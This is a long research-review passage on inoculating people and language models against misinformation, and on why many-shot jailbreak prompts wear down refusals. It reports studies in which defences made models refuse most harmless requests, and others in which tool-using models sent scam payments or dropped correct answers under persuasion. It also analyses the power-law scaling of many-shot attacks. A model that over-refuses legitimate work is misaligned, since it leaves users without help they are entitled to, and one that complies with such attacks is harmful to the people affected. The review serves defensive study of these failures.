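In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether inoculation makes people more discerning, using five studies with 7,286 people. They based their headlines on actual true and false stories and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. A video about emotional manipulation helped people notice it, but didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones. Pairing the video with a prompt to think about accuracy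 did help them tell the headlines apart, because they believed more of the true ones.

Many successful tests of inoculation measure only whether people recognize manipulation techniques. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy et al., 2026) reports a field experiment that placed a 19-second advertisement in the Instagram feeds of 375,597 people aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. The advertisement warned them about emotional manipulation and used an invented scare story linking yoga to cancer as a weakened example. Up to ten days later, a poll showed an invented headline and asked whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma.

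Of 403 respondents who had watched at least half the video, 59.6% chose the correct answer, fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of 403 in a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, though the researchers could not tell whether the same people had answered. An earlier randomised field experiment on YouTube found a smaller improvement of about 5 to 10% in recognising techniques.

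A gap of 21 percentage points is impressive for such a short video, but it may overstate the effect. Instagram doesn't allow true random assignment, so the researchers used birth months to separate the groups. Only about 12% of the people who were shown the video watched enough of it to qualify for the poll, and they may have been more attentive to begin with. Fewer than 1% of the people polled responded.

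The poll also cannot separate discrimination from bias, because it contained no harmless headline and did not offer "not manipulative" as an answer. Someone who had just learned about fearmongering might have chosen "fearmongering" for almost any headline.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, by Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), included true claims. From 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, they compiled a list of 13 groups of persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions:

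- no briefing
- a prompt to think about accuracy
- a reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false
- a briefing on the strategies, with practice and feedback
- the same briefing together with the reminder

Each person rated 7 true claims and 13 false ones for believability on a 7-point scale. A language model had written all the false claims.

The full briefing widened the gap in belief between true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.39$). On topics that people found unfamiliar, the gap widened by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80). Average belief in true claims ranged only from 5.08 to 5.09 across the five conditions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of training need not make people cynical, and weaker evidence that it makes them more discerning. More people dropped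 out of the strategy briefings than out of the other conditions, so those who finished them may have been unusually motivated.

Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings to language models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the list of strategies without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its ratings of false claims did not fall, so it became worse at telling them apart. With the reminder added, it told them apart much better than with no briefing. A defence can evidently make a model indiscriminately suspicious too, even when a slightly different version of it helps.

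### The same test for refusals

For a chat model, a hit is a refusal of a harmful request and a false alarm is a refusal of a harmless one. Attack success rate, the share of attacks that draw a harmful answer, measures only how the model handles harmful requests. A defence that lowers it may have made the model better at telling the two kinds of request apart, as in group A, or only readier to refuse, as in group B. Developers can tell which only by also testing the defence on harmless requests. The models fine-tuned on refusals alone in *$C$-$\Delta\Theta$* are an extreme case of the second kind, since they refused nearly all harmful prompts and, in the worst case, 99.2% of harmless ones.

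A fair test also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Well-known true headlines can hide a rise in suspicion because nobody doubts them. A request for a soup recipe can hide over-refusal for the same reason. For many-shot pressure, some of the harmless requests should come at the end of long prompts full of examples, because short questions would not reveal whether a model treats all such prompts as attacks.

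## Does inoculating a language model against false or manipulative claims work?

Inoculation works in part. Fine-tuning on labelled falsehoods makes models reject more false claims and, in one set of experiments, act on fewer of them. A forewarning in the prompt also helps most models. Adding a rebuttal of an example, the kind of defence that protects people best, has helped almost no more than a forewarning alone. Some defences have also made models refuse legitimate requests along with harmful ones.

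### Proposals to immunise models

In a 2026 comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, the Cambridge psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko argued that language models need immunising against misinformation. In the study that prompted the comment, described in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, researchers at Mount Sinai gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false health information. The information came from social media, real hospital discharge notes to which the researchers had added one invented recommendation, and simulated cases. The models tended to accept false claims written in confident clinical prose. Most of the kinds of fallacious argument that the researchers wrapped around a false claim made the models less likely to accept it.

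This finding complicates the analogy with people. Inoculation games teach players to notice manipulative techniques, but most of the fallacies tested already made these models warier. The models were most vulnerable to plain, authoritative text, which contains no such technique.

Van der Linden and Kyrychenko suggest using inoculation prompting for this purpose. Developers would fine-tune a model on false health claims while instructing it to produce misinformation. They predict that when a later prompt asks the model to be helpful instead, it will be more likely to answer truthfully or push back on false claims. The procedure has little in common with McGuire's apart from the name, because the model practises producing falsehoods and never sees one refuted.

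In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) stay closer to the original idea of inoculation by fine-tuning a model on false claims, each labeled as false and paired with a correction. They call this "model immunization", a term also used for the unrelated practice of protecting weights against harmful retraining. They argue that existing methods teach truthfulness only indirectly. Filtering falsehoods out of the training data removes particular claims without teaching a model to reject others, and training on human preferences mixes truthfulness with helpfulness and style.

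Raza and colleagues recommend that labelled falsehoods make up 5 to 10% of the fine-tuning tokens and cover many topics and styles. They also recommend storing the falsehoods apart from the model's ordinary training data, so that none is mistaken for a fact. The aim is for the model to learn the features of misleading language, such as vague attribution and invented citations, and to recognise them in claims it has never seen. The Mount Sinai results cast some doubt on this aim, since models can fail on false claims that have few of these features.

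### What the labelled falsehoods achieved

For their main experiment, Raza and colleagues collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, with corrections from fact-checkers. They mixed these with 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs, so one example in twenty was a labelled falsehood. They then fine-tuned four open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards.

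Average accuracy rose from 40.1% to 52.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The models also rejected 76.0% of 200 false claims held out of training, up from 45.8%. Their average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only half a point.

Another experiment tested for something like umbrella protection, in which training on one topic also protects against false claims on others. After training on health misinformation alone, a model rejected 84.2% of false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. The untrained models rejected between 41.5% and 51.0% of a mixed set of claims, so some protection probably spread to other topics. Raza and colleagues don't report the untrained models' scores by topic, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

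They also varied the share of labelled falsehoods in the training data for one model, Mistral-7B. The model rejected 47.5% of false claims with no labelled falsehoods, 64.5% at a 2% share, 79.0% at 5%, 83.5% at 10% and 85.0% at 20%, so most of the improvement was reached by 5%. Its MMLU score fell from 58.4 with no labelled falsehoods to 57.1 at 10% and 55.2 at 20%, with more than half of the drop occurring between 10% and 20%.

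These gains are hard to interpret because the experiment has no model fine-tuned on the truthful pairs alone. The scores for a dose of zero come from the untrained model. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the extra training, whatever its content. Probably not all of it did, since rejection kept rising as the share of falsehoods grew.

A more serious problem is that the training data and the rejection test contained only false claims, so a model could have done well by learning to contradict every claim, without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. The gain on TruthfulQA is some evidence against this explanation, because the model has to answer questions there, but those questions are designed to elicit false answers, so a habit of contradiction could also help. Raza and colleagues acknowledge the risk, giving the example of a model that refuses to discuss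 vaccines at all, and leave over-refusal for later work.

### From doubting a message to acting on it

A model can call a message untrustworthy and still follow its instructions. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both the judgment and the action in models that could use tools, that is, issue commands to other software. The tools were simulated and could submit a form, send a payment, share a message or add a calendar event.

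Kanaan and colleagues used language models to write 196 false notices from fictional organisations, each with a legitimate counterpart. Of the false notices, 79 looked like familiar scams and sought payments or credentials, while 117 gave wrong information about schedules, places or procedures. A model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, a user then asked it to carry out the action in the notice. The researchers counted the outcome as harmful if the model issued a complete command with the damaging content.

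The five models often acted on notices they distrusted, complying with 27% to 99% of those they had rated 3 or lower, depending on the model. Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every notice seeking payments or credentials, but it acted on 48% of the logistics notices, despite giving them an average rating of 1.70. The models could not check many of the logistics notices, and the user had explicitly asked for the action, so compliance there is less alarming than paying a scammer would be.

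Two further tests confirmed that ratings and actions can diverge. Adding obvious signs of a scam to the notices lowered the average rating by 0.96 points but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. The user's wording had a much larger effect on actions. When the user forwarded the notice and left the decision to the model, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, but legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion.

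When the models were not asked for a rating, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, and by 27 points for the notices seeking payments or credentials. A safety test that asks a model to assess a message before acting will therefore make the model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

### Forewarnings and worked rebuttals

Kanaan and colleagues next tried to protect the models with a message placed before the notice. A 44-word forewarning said that urgent deadlines, account checks and fees are often used in fraud, and advised independent verification. Two longer messages, called prebunks, each combined a warning with an example of misinformation and a refutation. One prebunk took its example from news-style reports, and the other from notices in the same style as the attacks. The control was an unrelated message about as long as the prebunks.

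The table gives the percentage of false notices on which each model acted, and the percentage of genuine requests it carried out correctly.

| Model | False: no message | False: unrelated message | False: forewarning | False: news-style prebunk | False: notice-style prebunk | Genuine: no message | Genuine: forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 74 | 53 | 62 | 63 | 96 | 78 |
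| Gemma-2-9B | 83 | 87 | 79 | 81 | 82 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72 | 73 | 52 | 56 | 57 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29 | 29 | 7 | 16 | 11 | 89 | 48 |

Compared with the unrelated message, the forewarning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models and had almost no effect on the fifth, Qwen3-14B. Neither prebunk worked better than the forewarning on any model, and on Llama the forewarning worked significantly better than both.

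In people, the reverse is usually true, and a rebuttal protects more reliably than a warning. Poor examples could partly explain the difference. The news-style prebunk drew on a collection of machine-written reports, and two annotators who checked 150 of them found none that was verifiably false. The prebunk may therefore have refuted claims that were true or unverifiable, which might not prepare a model to resist false ones. But the notice-style prebunk used false notices resembling the attacks, and it did no better.

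An earlier, smaller experiment by Kanaan and colleagues leaves open the possibility that rebuttals help. It used 20 notices written by the researchers, with five attempts at each. Gemma-2-27B took the harmful action in 77% of attempts with no message, 44% after a forewarning and 23% after a prebunk with a hand-written example. It still completed about 90% of genuine requests after either message. The two messages worked about equally well on Gemma-2-9B, but the forewarning worked better on Llama, which took the harmful action in 20% of attempts after the forewarning and 32% after the prebunk. A good example may help some models, but these results don't provide a way to predict which ones.

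After a forewarning, Gemini's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but its legitimate actions also fell, from 89% to 48%. If a failure to complete a genuine request counts as a false alarm, $d'$ for Gemini's actions dropped from about 1.8 to 1.4. The model acted less often and was slightly worse at choosing when to act. Yet its credibility ratings separated false notices from genuine ones better after the forewarning than before, so someone who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the forewarning had made the model more discerning.

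Forewarnings look more useful when a model's whole task is to spot disinformation. In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) had five models analyse a text for malicious aims, such as undermining public institutions. Each model then judged the text, given its own analysis and a warning that malicious intent might be present. This raised the average F1 score, which penalises both missed disinformation and legitimate texts wrongly flagged, from 0.716 to 0.778 in English, a relative gain of 9%. In six other languages the gain was about 20%. The comparison does not separate the effect of the warning from that of the analysis, and the experiment did not test whether the models would act on what they read.

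### Training models to decline

Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones. They trained the models to take the requested action when a notice was genuine. When it was false, the models were to take no action and reply with a fixed sentence, which explained that the message showed signs of being false and recommended checking with an official source. Control models received the same amount of training on genuine notices only.

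The test used 204 real attacks from archives: 104 false claims that fact-checkers had recorded and 100 fraudulent text messages. The researchers adapted these to the simulated tools and tested each model with and without the credibility question. The table shows percentages, averaged over three training runs for the fine-tuned models.

| Model and test | Harmful actions: untrained | Harmful actions: trained on genuine notices only | Harmful actions: trained to decline false notices | Genuine requests completed: trained to decline false notices |
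|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5 | 97.2 | 27.3 | 96.6 |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2 | 97.9 | 70.9 | 99.3 |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8 | 98.7 | 15.5 | 83.9 |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6 | 98.7 | 43.8 | 99.0 |

Together with the rating question, this is the strongest evidence that inoculating a model can work. After training on a few hundred machine-written notices, both models declined most of the real attacks, which differed from the training data in source and wording. Llama kept nearly all of its usefulness, while Gemma lost some. The news-style prebunk had much less effect on the untrained models, leaving harmful actions at 56.4% for Llama and 85.3% for Gemma.

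Training on genuine notices alone, which served as the control, made both models more willing to carry out attacks. Training Llama to decline reduced harmful actions by about 70 percentage points compared with the control and about 50 points compared with the untrained model. The second figure is the better guide for a developer deciding whether to train at all, but the control rules out the possibility that any fine-tuning on this format would have made the models safer.

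Without the rating question, the protection was much weaker. Llama acted on 70.9% of the attacks, and its results varied so much between training runs that the 95% interval for the benefit over the control included zero. Gemma acted on 43.8%. The question itself seems to have made the models more cautious. They were not just repeating a practised format, because the training data contained no rating questions. Gemma also completed fewer genuine requests with the question (83.9%) than without it (99.0%).

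This dependence on one preceding question is a bad sign for robustness to many-shot pressure. If a trained model refuses only when reminded about credibility shortly before the request, a prompt full of compliant examples could plausibly lead it to comply. Kanaan and colleagues did not test this or any other long interaction. They also used the same four tools in training and testing, so the experiment does not show whether the models would decline unfamiliar kinds of action.

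Adding the news-style prebunk to the trained models, with the rating question in place, cut harmful actions further, to 12.9% for Llama and 7.4% for Gemma. But the models then completed only 76.0% and 71.6% of genuine requests, and Kanaan and colleagues advise against combining the defences.

### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

A conversation poses a problem that a single notice doesn't, because a user who disagrees with a model may be right. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a test for this called DuET-PD. It has 2,246 multiple-choice questions, 1,300 on professional knowledge and 946 on safety, where the correct option is the safe one. The researchers spent three turns trying to talk a model into a wrong answer if it had answered correctly, or trying to correct it if it hadn't. After every turn they asked the question again, without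 keeping that check in the conversation.

GPT-4o, the strongest of the nine models, answered 55.9% of the knowledge questions correctly before misleading persuasion and 27.3% after it, abandoning about half of its correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 96.7% of its correct answers on knowledge questions and 94.2% on safety questions. The first turn usually caused the largest drop in accuracy.

Arguments were often not needed to change the models' answers. When the user asserted the wrong answer in each turn without giving a reason, the open models abandoned 76.0% of their correct answers, as many as under the most effective elaborated appeal. Content mattered more for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which abandoned 32.2% of correct answers after bare repetition and 40.9% after appeals to evidence. For the open models, a defence that works by refuting arguments would therefore have had little to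 refute, and a many-shot prompt would also give it little to refute.

Tan and colleagues tried three remedies on Llama-3.1-8B. The simplest was an instruction in the prompt to be cautious, weigh evidence and accept correct information. The other two used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The "resist" version rewarded correct initial answers and rebuttals of misleading appeals. The "holistic" version also rewarded accepting valid corrections.

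The table shows how often the model changed its answer after three turns. Lower figures are better when the persuasion is misleading, and higher figures are better when it corrects a wrong answer.

| Treatment | Safety: misled | Safety: corrected | Knowledge: misled | Knowledge: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 71.7% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Cautious prompt | 81.1% | 87.3% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
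| Resist training | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| Holistic training | 14.0% | 70.3% | 73.5% | 89.4% |

On safety questions, the resist-trained model resisted persuasion indiscriminately, hardly ever giving up an answer whether it was right or wrong. A test made only of misleading persuasion would have ranked this as the best defence by far. But the training also raised the model's initial accuracy on safety questions from 72.0% to 90.0%, so it had fewer wrong answers to correct.

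After holistic training, the model was much better at telling corrections from misleading appeals on safety questions, where it accepted 70.3% of corrections and only 14.0% of misleading appeals. It remained easy to mislead on knowledge questions. One reason may be that a model can often recognise the safe option from its wording, but must know why an answer in chemistry or law is correct to defend it. The safety result is encouraging for refusals, which are more like the safety questions than the knowledge questions.

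The test questions were new, but the training conversations used the same persuasion techniques and the same three-turn length as the test. The results show that a small model can learn to hold a safe answer for three turns against familiar tactics. Results could differ for longer conversations or unfamiliar tactics.

### Training a model to give in or hold out

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* aimed to make the model more resistant to persuasion, but training for an unrelated purpose can make a model less resistant. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) studied 1,049 games in which one model tried to persuade another to donate to a cause. The second model started with $100 and was told to keep as much as it could, but it could donate if it judged that reasonable. Each side had up to ten turns.

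Which model held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount transferred, while which model asked for it explained 2%. When Sadab and colleagues left out the most extreme models, these figures were 22% and 4%. Models that refused the opening request more often tended to lose less money overall (rank correlation −0.73).

Sadab and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues. The assistant was always the persuader, so the data contained almost no examples of declining a request. When the model played the holder again, its probability of conceding something on the opening turn rose from 0.14 to 0.71, and the share of the money it gave away rose from 12.4% to 83.5%. No request in the game was prohibited, so a standard test of harmful requests would have missed the change.

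The reverse experiment trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 842 turns from games in which two very resistant models had given nothing away. Training cut the share of its money that the small model lost from 94.8% to 1.0%, and the trained model kept everything through all ten turns in 98% of games. This effect was larger and lasted longer than that of any prompt-based defence.

It is also an easier test than it looks, because the instruction told the model to keep its money and the game had no requests it should have granted, so refusing everything was close to the ideal strategy. The resist-trained model in DuET-PD would probably have done well too. The evidence that refusals were lost comes from only one base model and one set of dialogues, and the evidence that they returned comes from one small model trained once. The persuasion experiment also had no comparison model trained on similar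 dialogues that included refusals, so we can't tell whether their absence caused the collapse.

One pattern in the games is more directly relevant to long prompts. When a model's initial concession was $5 or less, it went on to give away everything in 4% of games, compared with 95% when the initial concession was above $50. This is consistent with models continuing the pattern set by their earlier turns, but it doesn't prove that one concession causes the next, because generous models make large opening concessions and would probably lose anyway.

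### How far the results reach

A model has to judge whether a notice is true, often without the relevant facts, but it can usually recognise a harmful request from its content, even when everything in the prompt is true. Refusals may therefore be harder to break than the failures on logistics notices in *Beyond Belief* suggest. Gemini's perfect record against notices seeking payments or credentials may be the closer comparison.

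The pressure also differs. Kanaan and colleagues presented one notice at a time, Tan and colleagues allowed three turns of persuasion, and the negotiations ended after ten turns on each side. In all of these experiments, another party tried to change the model's answer but the model wrote its own replies, whereas a many-shot prompt also supplies the model's replies. None of the experiments varied the number of compliant examples, so they cannot show whether a trained refusal would persist despite such examples or how quickly it would weaken.

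## Why do many examples wear down a refusal?

Each additional example of compliance makes a harmful answer slightly more likely, and the increases follow a regular curve. Researchers understand the shape of this curve better than its cause.

### The power law

Counting harmful answers is a crude way to track a weakening refusal. A model may refuse every time after one shot and after eight, even though a harmful answer has become more probable in between. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers, which is lower when the model finds an answer more probable. For a final question $q^*$ and a harmful answer $a^*$, after $n$ example questions and answers, it is

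$$\text{NLL} = -\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_n, a_n, q^*)$$

An NLL of 0 means the model is certain to give that answer, and an NLL of 2 means a probability of about 14%. Anil and colleagues averaged the NLL over many questions and found that it followed a power law:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NLL}] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

- $n$ is the number of shots.
- $C$ sets the starting height of the curve, or intercept. If $K$ is zero, $C$ is the NLL after one shot.
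- $\alpha$ is the slope, which determines how quickly the NLL falls as shots accumulate.
- $K$ is a floor that the NLL approaches but never reaches, however many shots the prompt contains.

When $K = 0$, taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log \text{NLL} = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

This is a straight line on a log-log plot. Each doubling of the shots multiplies the NLL by $2^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times as many shots halve the NLL. If $K$ is above zero, the line flattens as it nears the floor.

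The formula is an approximation. It gives an infinite NLL at zero shots, and the measured lines became straight only after enough shots. Anil and colleagues got a closer fit at small numbers of shots by replacing $n$ with $1 + n/n_c$, where $n_c$ is another fitted constant. They acknowledge that the extra constant alone might explain the improvement.

### Measurements on the models of 2023

The original measurements are mainly of historical interest because they come from 2023 models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B). On yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits, the results for all five models eventually followed a straight line on log-log axes. The table shows the percentage of Claude 2.0's answers that were harmful for four kinds of request.

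| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

These percentages hardly changed up to eight shots, but the NLL was already falling along a power law. The slope was similar for all four kinds of request, even though their content was very different.

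Attacks succeeded less often against some later models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) reports attack success rates at 256 shots of 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. The questions and grader differed from those used to test Claude 2.0, so the figures don't measure progress since that model. But the rates for both models rose as the prompts grew longer.

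### Why the slope and the floor matter most

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous once the NLL of a harmful answer falls to 2. Setting the formula equal to 2 and solving for $n$ gives the number of shots needed:

$$n^* = \left(\frac{C}{2 - K}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The following values are invented to show what a defence would gain by changing each part of the formula.

| Model | $C$ | $\alpha$ | $K$ | Shots needed |
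|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Intercept doubled | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 400 |
| Slope halved | 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Floor raised to 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 400 |
| Floor raised to 1.9 | 20 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 40,000 |
| Floor raised above 2 | 20 | 0.5 | 2.1 | never reached |

With a slope of 0.5, doubling the intercept always means the attacker needs four times as many shots. Halving the slope squares the number of shots needed, so it helps more when the model was already harder to attack. If a model initially gave way at 1,000 shots, doubling the intercept would raise the limit to 4,000, and halving the slope would raise it to a million. Context windows grew about 250-fold in one year, which would quickly cancel a fourfold gain.

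A large enough rise in the intercept can still be useful. In this example, multiplying $C$ by ten moves the limit to 10,000 shots, which may be more than a model's context window can hold. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough for a model with a limited window, but they doubt that it's a lasting solution. Their training experiments mostly raised the intercept. A gentler slope also only delays the attack. Only a slope of zero or a floor above the danger level protects the model at every length.

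The threshold of 2 suits a short answer such as "yes" or "no". The NLL of a longer answer is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of all its tokens, so it is often in the hundreds even when the model is quite likely to comply in other words. For longer answers, a fall in NLL shows that the pressure is working, but it doesn't directly give the attack success rate.

### Evidence that this is ordinary in-context learning

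Anil and colleagues tested whether learning from harmless examples follows the same kind of law. They gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 examples from six ordinary test sets, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. The negative log-likelihood of the desired answers also fell as a power law in the number of examples.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to learn faster from examples, with steeper slopes, and needed fewer shots before they gave harmful answers. This is further evidence that many-shot pressure relies on a general ability that improves with size. The pattern isn't universal. In an older family of models, a formula in which size changed the floor but not the slope fitted the results well on TruthfulQA and a set of school maths problems.

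Anil and colleagues also describe a simple mechanism that would produce a power law. In it, one component of a model averages information from all the examples, and the rest of the model uses only that average to answer. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the average approaches a fixed value, and its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The expected probability of a harmful answer then approaches its limit at the same rate, which corresponds to a slope of 1. They did not test whether real models work this way, and a fixed slope would not explain why larger Claude models had steeper slopes.

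Similar curves don't prove that many-shot pressure and ordinary learning from examples share a mechanism, since many unrelated processes follow power laws. If they do share one, weakening it would also harm useful learning, unless a defence could weaken only learning from harmful examples. Anthropic notes that a short context window would prevent the attack entirely, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs.

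In-context learning may not explain the whole effect. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that in several open models, the length of the prompt mattered more than the content of its examples, and attack success did not rise steadily with length. A general weakness on long inputs may therefore contribute. One possible reason is that the model gives less weight to the unsafe request as the surrounding text changes, which *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports in many-shot prompts and other kinds of attack.

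### Updating on which assistant is speaking

One explanation of the learning itself starts from the variety of writers in a model's training data, some helpful and polite, others malicious. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

$$P = w P_- + (1 - w) P_+$$

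Before any prompt, $w$ is the weight of the badly behaved component, $P_-$. Safety training makes $w$ very small but, on this account, not zero. The prompt then changes the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Text more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ raises $w$. Informally, the prompt serves as evidence of which kind of assistant is speaking, and the model continues as that assistant.

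If each sentence of bad behaviour adds an average of $\beta$ to the log odds in favour of $P_-$, that component takes over after roughly

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{1}{w}$$

sentences. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues found plausible values of 18 to 30 for $\log(1/w)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. With values of 20 and 5, the badly behaved component starts with a weight of about one in 500 million, yet four sentences are enough to bring it level with the other. Making it ten thousand times rarer would add fewer than two sentences. Reducing the initial probability of bad behaviour therefore gives surprisingly little protection, because the length of the prompt needed depends only on its logarithm.

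Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as the prompt. Their estimates implied that the chat model would change its behaviour after about three sentences, and it changed at a similar length. The result fits the theory, but the fine-tuned copy stands in for a component that may not exist separately in the model.

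The theory also explains why it matters who writes the assistant's replies. In an ordinary conversation, a model's early refusals are evidence for the well-behaved component, so a user needs more text to overcome them. In a many-shot prompt, the user writes the replies and replaces those refusals with examples of compliance.

The simplest version of the theory predicts the wrong curve, however. If every example added the same amount of evidence, the NLL would eventually fall exponentially, much faster than a power law. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, address this by letting the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples:

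$$\log \text{odds} = b + \gamma n^{1-\delta}$$

Here $b$ is the starting log odds of the unwanted behaviour, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, reduces the effect of later examples. As examples are added, the probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then quickly, then levelling off.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted this model to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to five sets of yes-or-no personality questions, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. Its predictions for data left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities. They also altered Llama's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Llama needed fewer examples to adopt the unwanted behaviour when they pushed the activations towards it, and more when they pushed them away, as if the starting odds had changed. The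 fitted equation could predict where the behaviour would take over.

This is good evidence that examples and changes in a model's internal state can have interchangeable effects. It is weaker evidence for Bayesian reasoning, because Bayes' rule alone does not make the hundredth independent example count for less than the tenth. Bigelow and colleagues introduced $\delta$ to match power laws others had already observed.

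In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared a Bayesian formula with a power law and two other curves. On small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian formula best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%. But on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.168 for the power law. Most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

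Their comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning is more informative about refusals. Tuning lowered the estimated starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought that behaviour back. The tuned model could evidently still learn the behaviour from a prompt.

### Reading examples as temporary training

Chen and colleagues explain many-shot pressure as implicit fine-tuning. They argue that harmful examples in the prompt change the model's computation much as training on them would, but the change lasts only while they remain there.

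They began by recording how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B represented a fixed harmful question after different numbers of examples. They used separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts to make a two-dimensional map of the models' activations, then plotted the question on it. After one example, the question lay among the harmful prompts. It moved steadily towards the harmless ones after two, four and eight examples, and by 16 it was entirely on their side. As the number of examples grew, the models represented the same question more like a request they would answer.

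To explain this drift, Chen and colleagues write the activation for a question $x$ as $Z(x; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. They then suppose that $N$ examples act like a small training step on those weights. If $g_i$ is the gradient for example $i$, the direction in which its training loss rises fastest, the activation changes by approximately

$$\Delta Z \approx -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x;\theta)\, g_i$$

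where $\eta$ is the size of the step. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the change as a straight line and drops all the curved terms. It is accurate when the step is small. Many-shot pressure is a concern precisely when the accumulated change is large enough to reverse the model's behaviour, so the approximation is least secure in the cases that matter most.

The derivation also assumes, following earlier theoretical work, that reading examples resembles a training step. Its formula divides the sum by $N$, so with a fixed $\eta$ it describes the average effect of the examples. Adding more examples of the same kind would leave that average about the same, so the formula would not explain why 16 shots move the activation further than two unless the effective step grew with the number of examples.

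The measured drift doesn't depend on the derivation, but it doesn't closely match behaviour. The question on the map had crossed to the harmless side by 16 shots, yet Qwen2.5-7B complied with only 22% of attacks at 32 shots. That question may have been unusually easy to shift, or crossing the boundary may make compliance more likely without being enough to cause it.

The Bayesian and fine-tuning accounts could both be true, since Bayesian updating describes the result of the model's computation and implicit fine-tuning describes a way the network might carry it out. Both predict a gradual build-up, so observing one can't decide between them. The order of examples is a better test. If each example adds a fixed amount of evidence, its position shouldn't matter, yet Chen and colleagues' SafeEnd defence, which adds one sample refusal, worked far better at the end of the prompt than at the beginning.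 Neither a simple sum of evidence nor the averaged formula above predicts this.

### Examples in place of arguments

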